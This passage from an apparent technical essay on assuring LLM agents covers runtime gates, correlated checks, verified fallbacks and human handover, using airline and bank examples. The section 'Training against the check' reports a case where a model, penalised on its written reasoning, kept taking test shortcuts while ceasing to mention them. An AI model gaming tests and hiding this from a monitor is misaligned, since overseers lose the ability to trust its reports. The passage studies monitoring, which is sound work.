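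Mixed panels can still help a great deal. In He and Yu (2026), *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, a single LLM validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes to computer infrastructure, while a diverse panel approved 0.3%. He and Yu tested only their own prototype, on scenarios inspired by real infrastructure. Besides using different models, the validators had different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and different limits on which records they could read, and some could veto a change. This suggests that the airline should give its second check different information, such as billing records, as well as a different model.

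### A complex agent behind a simple gate

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The assessors required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults at all.

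Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system *A* fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple system *B* is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Ignoring hardware breakdowns, the reactor is in danger only if *A* fails and *B* is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect *B*, which is that it fails whenever *A* does. Then

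$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ imperfect}) \times p_B = p_A \times p_B.$$

The last step assumes that, once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, learning that *B* is imperfect doesn't change the probability that *A* fails on a particular demand. This is much easier to accept than the assumption that two programs fail independently, because whether *B* is perfect doesn't vary with the difficulty of the demand. If $p_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ is 1 in 100, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000.

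In the airline's case, *A* is the agent and *B* is the gate with the short cancellation rule. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden cancellation in 1% of requests, and reviewers put the chance that the gate has any flaw that would let one through at 5%. The bound is then 0.05%. There is a 95% chance that no forbidden cancellations will get through and a 5% chance that the rate will be as high as 1%, so the bound is not a forecast of five forbidden cancellations in every 10,000 requests.

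The bound does not cover causes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the requirement should be. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the probability of such a cause and assume, again pessimistically, that the system would then always fail. The bound becomes approximately

$$C + p_A \times p_B.$$

If the airline puts *C* at 1%, the bound rises from 0.05% to 1.05%, and even a perfect gate would reduce it only to 1%. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that 1 in 100,000 could be plausible for *C* in a system like the reactor's, whose top-level requirements get intense scrutiny. An airline that forgot to require that the booking belong to the customer can't claim a value that low.

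The formula also gives the airline a reason to grade its tests separately from the gate, even if the gate is very simple. Tests can be used to estimate $p_A$ only if the test cases resemble real demands and the grader is right. If the airline grades its tests with the gate's own rule, a flaw in that rule, such as an omitted login requirement, makes the gate imperfect and also makes the agent's measured failure rate too low. Multiplying the two figures would then give false reassurance.

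An LLM judge can't replace *B*, because nobody could plausibly claim that it never fails. With a judge as the gate, the airline again needs the formula with the covariance, and measuring a small covariance takes a huge number of tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable systems. If two checks each failed once in 10,000 cases, independence would predict one joint failure in 100 million. The airline would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that.

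### Training against the check

The way engineers use two checks can also make them less useful. Suppose the airline has 100 draft versions of its agent. Fifty comply with the policy, 45 violate it in ways that the gate detects, and 5 violate it in ways that the gate misses. Fifty-five versions pass, and 50 of those (91%) comply. The engineers then rework the 45 that failed until the gate detects no violations. If 25 of them now comply and the other 20 violate the policy in ways that the gate misses, all 100 versions pass but only 75 comply. The airline has more compliant versions than before, but passing is now weaker evidence of compliance.

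The same thing can happen when a developer trains a model with a check's verdict as part of the reward. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward can produce more capable and better aligned agents if the optimisation is light. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without properly doing the task, for example by special-casing the tests a program has to pass.

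Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that looked for such words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

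This was a small run, separate from any production model. But in a comparable run, also by Google, the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

Optimising against a check is harmful only where the check differs from the requirement. If the gate's rule is correct and reads the login, the fare and the time from the airline's own systems, an agent that has learned never to trigger it has learned to follow the cancellation policy. The Gemini penalty was different because a model can stop writing about shortcuts and still take them. Training or tuning behind the gate improved the simulated drones' scores. The airline can therefore do the same with its agent, as long as it grades the result with something it didn't use in the tuning.

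Choosing between versions has a similar effect to training, and an airline that rents its LLM will do this often. Suppose engineers try 20 sets of instructions on the same 100 test cases, and all 20 would handle 90% of cases correctly in the long run. The best of them will typically score about 95% or 96% by luck. The winner would score about 90% on a fresh set of 100 cases, but that set is no longer fresh once somebody uses its results to change the agent.

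### Held-out cases from the same source

New test cases correct for luck and memorisation, but not for errors in the method that produces and grades the cases. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) used one method to produce both the tests and the gate's training data, though they kept the cases in the two sets separate. Their gate is a language model, called a guard, that receives the written policy and a proposed tool call before the call runs.

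The method starts with rule templates. For example, "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" might become "Each transfer must not exceed $500", paired with a small program that checks the amount. One LLM writes a request that should lead to either a violation or a permitted action. Another LLM, which is never given the policy, responds with a tool call. Software runs the call in a resettable practice environment, and an LLM judge then labels the call using the policy and the result. Shang and colleagues kept a test case only if the checking program could also return a verdict and a person approved the judge's label.

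The training data came from 698 scenarios and the tests from 254 others, 67 of which belonged to groups absent from training. Test results never influenced training. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, for ten rounds. They also tested it on two outside benchmarks: VIOLA, which contains recorded runs of several agents working together, and the web-agent benchmark by Wen and colleagues.

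| Test | Violations that got through, before training | After training | Legitimate runs blocked, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenarios, familiar groups | 19.6% | 8.2% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| New scenarios, new groups | 17.1% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| VIOLA | 27.1% | 18.8% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Web-agent benchmark | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 8.6% |

Training cut missed violations by more than half on the tests from the same method, by less than a third on VIOLA, and not at all on the web-agent benchmark. We would expect this pattern if the guard had partly learned patterns specific to that method, but the results don't prove that it did. The web-agent cases often lack the information needed to judge them, and when they included it, the guard missed almost nothing even before training. VIOLA has only 18 legitimate runs, so the rise in blocked runs there is a single run.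 Shang and colleagues also used part of VIOLA to develop the software that connected it to the guard.

Separating the training and test scenarios shows that the guard had not simply memorised its training cases. But both sets use the same ten kinds of rule, and Claude models wrote the requests, proposed the calls and labelled them in both. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that these models may share biases. The filter adds another overlap, because any requirement that the checking program can't express, such as "do not mislead customers", is missing from both sets. A high score is therefore no evidence that the guard can enforce such a requirement.

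An airline could use one practice environment for both purposes, since building two would be expensive and resetting a database involves little judgement. It could then have people who haven't seen the templates write some of the test cases from the policy and from customers' complaints. If the guard does much worse on those cases, the airline would have reason to trust its results on the other cases less.

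### What a shared check still offers

A gate that uses the same check as the tests is still useful, even though it can't stop any violation that the test check missed. If drift introduces 50 new faults after release, a check that detects 80% of violations will stop 40 of them. The gate can also help even if nothing changes after release, because tests can miss rare violations. An agent that attempts a forbidden cancellation in one conversation out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of making no attempt in 300 test conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, it will make about ten attempts daily, and the gate will stop every one that its rule covers.

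The checks can also be too different for their disagreements to be useful. Two independent checks that are each right 95% of the time will disagree on 9.5% of cases, which is 950 a day for this airline. If both apply the cancellation policy, staff can reread the policy, decide which check was wrong and correct it. But if the test measures whether the customer was satisfied and the gate checks whether the fare was refundable, both can be right when they disagree, which leaves nothing to correct. Staff will probably learn to ignore the disagreements, including the few that reveal a real fault.

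The airline can avoid this by having two teams separately implement the same written requirement and settling any disagreement by checking it. Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked from one specification and made some of the same mistakes, so the airline should expect its two teams to share some too, along with any mistake in the policy itself.

The airline can estimate how independent its checks are. Suppose staff collect 200 human-confirmed violations, some from tests and some from complaints, and run both checks on them. Each check misses 40. If the misses were independent, about 8 violations would get past both checks. If 16 do, the correlation is 0.25, and the second check stops 60% of what the first one misses instead of 80%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples in a similar way. The sample must include violations that neither check found, or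 the overlap will look smaller than it is. Those are the hardest to collect, since the airline usually learns of them only after a customer has lost a seat.

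## What would a verified fallback for an LLM agent look like?

Even a gate that catches every violation only keeps the agent from making things worse, so something else has to deal with whatever the agent had already started. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's driverless taxis to stop where they were or pull over with their hazard lights on, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Some blocked intersections and made the gridlock worse, and Waymo suspended its service across the city. In a starker example from *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, an LLM is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, and a guardrail that makes it refuse to act can cause the crash.

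### A transfer that stops halfway

Software can also stop at a bad moment. Suppose a bank's agent is sending $500 from a customer to her landlord, who has an account at another bank. The agent debits the customer's account and sends the other bank an instruction to credit the landlord. No reply comes, so the agent proposes to send the instruction again, but the gate blocks this because it could pay the landlord twice. If everything stops there, the $500 has left the customer's account and nobody knows whether the landlord has received it.

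The transfer has five states:

```
Ready --debit--> Debited --send--> Pending --accept--> Credited
                 |     ^              |
              refund   +----reject----+
                 |
                 v
              Reversed
```

The fallback is a rule-based program with no LLM in it. Engineers list the states it can handle by working backwards. They start with Ready, Credited and Reversed because no money is missing in these states. They keep adding any state in which the program can take a step that leads only to states already on the list. Debited qualifies because a refund leads to Reversed.

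Whether Pending qualifies depends on the landlord's bank. If the routine refunds the customer after the credit has gone through, her bank loses $500, and if it sends the credit again, the landlord may receive $1,000. *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that a timeout is never evidence that an action did not happen, so the lack of a reply doesn't show whether the credit went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives three conditions, any of which makes a retry safe: evidence that the first attempt did not run, an action that has no further effect when repeated, or a receiver that discards duplicates.

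The routine can safely resend the credit if the landlord's bank processes each reference number only once and answers any repeat with the original result. That answer moves the transfer to Credited or back to Debited. Both states are on the list, so Pending qualifies too.

| State | If the other bank ignores repeats | If it treats every message as new |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
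| Debited | Refund the customer | Refund the customer |
| Pending | Resend until a reply comes | No safe step |
| Credited | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
| Reversed | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |

In the right-hand column, sending the credit takes the transfer into a state that the routine can't handle. The gate would have to block that step, so the agent could debit the customer only to refund her. It makes more sense to refuse the debit. Let *F* be the set of states from which the routine can finish or reverse the transfer, including those where nothing remains to be done. The gate should let the agent start only if

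$$\text{Reach}(\text{Ready}) \subseteq F,$$

which is the Simplex rule with *F* as the recoverable set. Here, though, Reach covers every state the agent could enter during the whole transfer, because the gate may refuse at any point.

The routine also needs enough time. If the agent takes at most *a* minutes, the routine takes at most *f*, and the bank has promised a result by time *D*, the agent may start at time *t* only if

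$$t + a + f \le D.$$

If the promise is for 17:00, and the agent is allowed five minutes and the routine 40, the gate should refuse new transfers after 16:15. The 40 minutes are based on an assumption about how quickly the landlord's bank replies. If the bank never replies, the transfer stays in Pending, however well the engineers have verified the routine.

In the terms of Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, the debit is compensable because a later step can make up for it. Sending the credit is the pivot, or point of no return, and the steps after it must be retryable. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* advises placing irreversible steps after all critical checks. The bank's gate should therefore check the amount, the landlord's account number and the customer's consent before the credit goes out, and preferably before the debit.

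### Five tests for a fallback

The routine suggests five tests for any fallback:

1. It works from every state in which the gate may refuse an action.
2. It is simple enough for people to verify.
3. It finishes in time.
4. It does not depend on the component that failed.
5. It meets the obligations that the agent has already incurred.

Obligations include promises as well as debts. If the agent told the customer that her rent payment would arrive today, a refund returns her money but leaves the rent unpaid. The routine should therefore try to complete the payment first and reverse it only if that fails.

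Engineers can prove something about most of the usual candidates, but often not the part that matters most:

| Fallback | What engineers can prove | What they can only test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The blocked action does not run | What the agent does next |
| Read-only mode | The agent changes nothing, if it holds no credentials for writing | Whether it still helps the customer |
| Compensating transactions | The program calls the listed undo steps in the right order | Whether outside systems carry them out |
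| Scripted workflow | Every listed state leads to an acceptable end | Whether the list matches reality |
| Human handover | The case enters a queue and the agent stops acting | How long people take and how well they decide |
| Weaker model | The software switches when a classifier flags a request | What the weaker model does |
| Learned policy | The software switches when an estimate crosses a limit | Whether the estimate is right and the policy recovers |

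### Stopping and undoing

Refusal is simple and immediate. It is enough in Ready, but in Debited it leaves the customer without her money. Refusal can also look better in a test than it is. Pandya and colleagues gave a simulated car a guardrail that could only stop. It had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails they compared because it ended the simulation before the crash, but the car reached its goal no more often than without the guardrail. LLM agents also tend to get stuck after a refusal, as the verifier experiments showed.

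Read-only mode lets the agent keep answering questions but, like refusal, can't undo what it has already done. It suits an airline agent that has not yet changed anything, but not one that needs to return $500.

The idea of undoing completed steps goes back at least to *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which proposed splitting a long database transaction into smaller ones. If they don't all complete, compensating transactions make up for the ones that did. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls rollback the most demanding of its six ways to interrupt an agent, because tools that change something must also offer a way to undo the change.

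Restoring a saved copy of the agent is not enough, because it doesn't reverse anything the agent did outside its own memory. It can also do harm, since an agent restored to the moment before a payment may make the payment again. Some actions, such as sending an email, often can't be undone.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a rollback system that works with existing agents. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and as a last resort undoes each completed call before the ones it depends on. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, RAC raised the success rate from 82% to 97%, though runs in which the agent gave up cleanly could also count as successes.

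A harder task asked the agent to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC managed this in two of three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of three with the stronger GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 hallucinated, though three attempts are too few to tell. By default, RAC's recovery manager uses an LLM to determine which tool undoes which, and with what inputs, although their paper describes the manager as deterministic. Developers can instead specify both in advance, which a verified fallback would require.

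RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a way to undo the tool's action, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the transfer example, if nobody had listed an undo step for sending the credit, RAC would treat that call like a harmless lookup and refund the debit, and the customer and her landlord could both end up with the $500. A safer default would be to treat every unlisted tool as irreversible and require a person's approval before the agent uses it.

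The undo steps can fail too. Microsoft recommends recording how far a rollback has got and making each step safe to repeat. If the bank's routine refunds the customer and crashes before recording it, a restart will attempt a second refund, so refunds need reference numbers as much as credits do. The routine should also check the customer's balance afterwards, because a refund tool could return "success" when no money has moved. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, point out a similar problem in engineering, where an agent can save a design file without changing the dimension it was supposed to change.

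Approval of a recovery plan, like any other approval, can become outdated, so the checker in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) rechecks the state and the permissions before each step. But if the bank's main gate has crashed and blocks everything, it will also block the refund. The refund routine therefore needs a rule that doesn't rely on the main gate, such as "return the same amount to the same account, once". That rule is short enough to verify together with the routine.

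*POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before anyone approves the action, so a reviewer can inspect them first. These precomputed steps resemble the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex. However, POLAR checks them against the current state and doesn't simulate the complete state after the action, from which recovery would start.

Undoing earlier steps is sometimes the wrong response. In an example from Microsoft, a traveller has booked three flights but can't get a room at her chosen hotel. She would probably prefer another hotel to losing the flights, so Microsoft says she should choose.

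### Scripts and validated solvers

The bank's routine is a scripted workflow, and it can pass all five tests because somebody listed its states in advance, but it covers only one kind of transfer. An agent is useful partly because it can handle requests that nobody wrote a script for, and then there may be nothing to fall back on. However, the bank needs scripts only for actions that can leave something unfinished, not for every conversation. If an agent can answer any question but has only five tools that change data, the engineers may need only a few scripts.

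*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to engineering and space operations. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a validated solver, a program that calculates the physics, makes the final decision. The paper maps these parts onto Simplex and calls the solver the "verified tier".

Validation usually means comparing a program's results with measurements or other trusted results, which doesn't prove that the program can return a system to safety. For example, a solver can show that a proposed manoeuvre would cause a collision without offering a safe one. GURU's design also allows a detect-and-avoid algorithm in this role, which comes closer to a Simplex baseline because it can steer an aircraft away from danger.

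GURU's clearest result came on aircraft shapes it had not encountered before, where the share of airflow simulations that converged (settled on a stable answer) rose from under 1% to 74% of 100 cases. This measures useful work, not recovery after a refusal. Grosvenor and colleagues write that their applications are not equally mature as demonstrations for certification, and that parts of the reactor design remain research targets.

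### How much can people take over?

A person can deal with situations that no script covers, so human handover does well on the range of states it can handle. It does much worse on time. If an airline's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the gate escalates 2% of them, at five minutes each, the daily work is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 5 = 1{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 16.7 \text{ hours}.$$

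One reviewer on duty around the clock, in shifts, would be busy only 69% of the time. But cases don't arrive evenly. On average λ = 8.33 arrive per hour, and a reviewer can handle μ = 12. If cases arrive at random and vary in length in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes, the average wait before a review begins is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)} = \frac{8.33}{12 \times 3.67} \approx 0.19 \text{ hours},$$

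or about 11 minutes. If the airline holds a cancelled seat for only ten minutes, many customers will lose theirs before anyone opens the case. With two reviewers on duty at all times, the average wait falls below a minute.

If a storm brought 200 cases in an hour, even two reviewers, who can clear 24 an hour between them, would leave the last customer waiting more than seven hours. Something similar happened during the San Francisco power cut. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Each request for confirmation may have been reasonable, but the power cut caused a spike in them, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

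An airline can't assume that its escalations are independent either. A storm, a fault in the runtime gate or an outage in the booking system could send thousands of cases to the same few clerks. Handover is therefore safe only if an automatic routine keeps the situation stable until a clerk is free. The airline could hold a seat until a clerk decides, rather than for a fixed ten minutes, and refuse new cancellations once the queue is too long. It would lose some ticket sales by doing so. The clerks also need a record of what the agent has already done, or they will face the same uncertainty as the routine in Pending. The tests of permission prompts in Claude Code also showed that people who review many requests catch fewer of the dangerous ones.

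### Switching to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the classifiers that flagged these requests, which were about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic told users whenever the weaker model answered. It deliberately tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and they sometimes flagged harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

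This fallback is not verified in the Simplex sense, because nobody has proved what Opus 4.8 will do with a request. The design reduces risk because a less capable model gives less help to somebody planning a cyberattack. That reasoning doesn't apply to the airline, where a weaker model may be more likely to cancel the wrong booking.

Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch. If the first model is overloaded, the developer gets an error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the original refusal stands, so a surge in requests can make this fallback unavailable, much as it overwhelms clerks. The fallback model may also refuse. When a classifier interrupts a reply partway through, the fallback model receives at most the text written so far, and the developer has to drop any tool call from before the switch. If the program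 had already started such a call, the fallback model would have no record of it. For the bank's transfer, the fallback model would need to read the state from the bank's own log.

### Learning the fallback

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to act as both monitor and fallback. They call it ReGuard. In their driving task, the margin $\ell(s)$ is the distance between the car and the nearest obstacle or road edge in state *s*. The value of a situation *z* is the smallest margin that the best possible policy π would leave from then on:

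$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

If *V* is negative, a collision is unavoidable. ReGuard learns to estimate this value for each action the agent proposes. When the estimate is zero or less, ReGuard replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest estimate. The states where *V* is at least zero correspond to the winning region of a shield, but ReGuard estimates them from simulated driving without proving anything about them.

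When ReGuard drove the simulated car itself, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, used in the same role with minimal reasoning, reached the goal in 39.5%, and a policy trained with direct access to the car's true position reached it in 85.2%. However, ReGuard recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. Missing such an action is the dangerous kind of error for a switching rule, because it leaves the agent in control when the fallback can no longer help. A Simplex proof rules out this error as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

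In a shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and GPT-4o did equally well without special training. As Pandya and colleagues acknowledge, their method needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, but few organisations have one for customers.

### Why the certificate must include the fallback and the switch

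A good fallback doesn't help if the switch comes too late. One policy that Pandya and colleagues tested reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. They then used it as the fallback for other agents, with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. The fallback brought no substantial improvement because a crash was often unavoidable by the time the monitor intervened. Testing the monitor and the policy separately might not have revealed this problem.

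*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish on a limited budget, while the planner sometimes issued faulty commands. Monitors that checked only driving safety never detected these mission faults. A monitor that also predicted whether a command would keep the mission achievable raised the success rate over 108 runs from about 44% to 73%.

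The fallback in that study slowed the car and kept it in its lane. In all 30 runs analysed as failures, the fallback had taken over but did not prevent the failure. Twenty-four of those runs included a failure of basic driving safety, and 21 took place in dense traffic. The monitor had predicted where the planner's command would lead, but not whether the fallback could still rescue the car from there. The cart's switching distance, by contrast, was based directly on the strength of its brakes. For vehicles and robots, Zheng and colleagues propose that testing supply the known failure modes and help set the switching thresholds, while verification supplies the monitors and safety constraints.

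Ordinary test conversations rarely reach the fallback, so they test it poorly. If the gate hands over in 2% of conversations, 300 tests will exercise the fallback about six times. A fallback that fails one time in ten has a 53% chance of passing all six, assuming the handovers are independent. Testers therefore have to force refusals. For the bank's transfer, they can interrupt the agent in every state, make the other bank accept, reject or ignore the credit, and crash the routine after each of its own steps. This gives at most a few dozen cases, which a program can run in full. A clean result shows that the routine handles the listed cases, but it doesn't measure how often real transfers would fail. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for their industrial agents, which made no hazardous changes in 29 cases. They treat that result as a measure of conformance to a fixed specification,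 not of the probability of safety.

Testers also need to run the combination of model, classifiers and fallback that customers will use. Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but it ran those tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The result is good evidence about the classifiers, but it doesn't show how much the released combination would have achieved. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets testers name the fallback models for an evaluation, so the score can cover the combination.

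A later change to the fallback can make that score outdated even if the main model stays the same. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* reports that flagged biology requests to Fable 5 now go to Claude Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Developers who use Anthropic's default routing get such changes automatically. They can instead name a fallback model they have tested themselves, and a certificate that covers the fallback would have to require them to do so.
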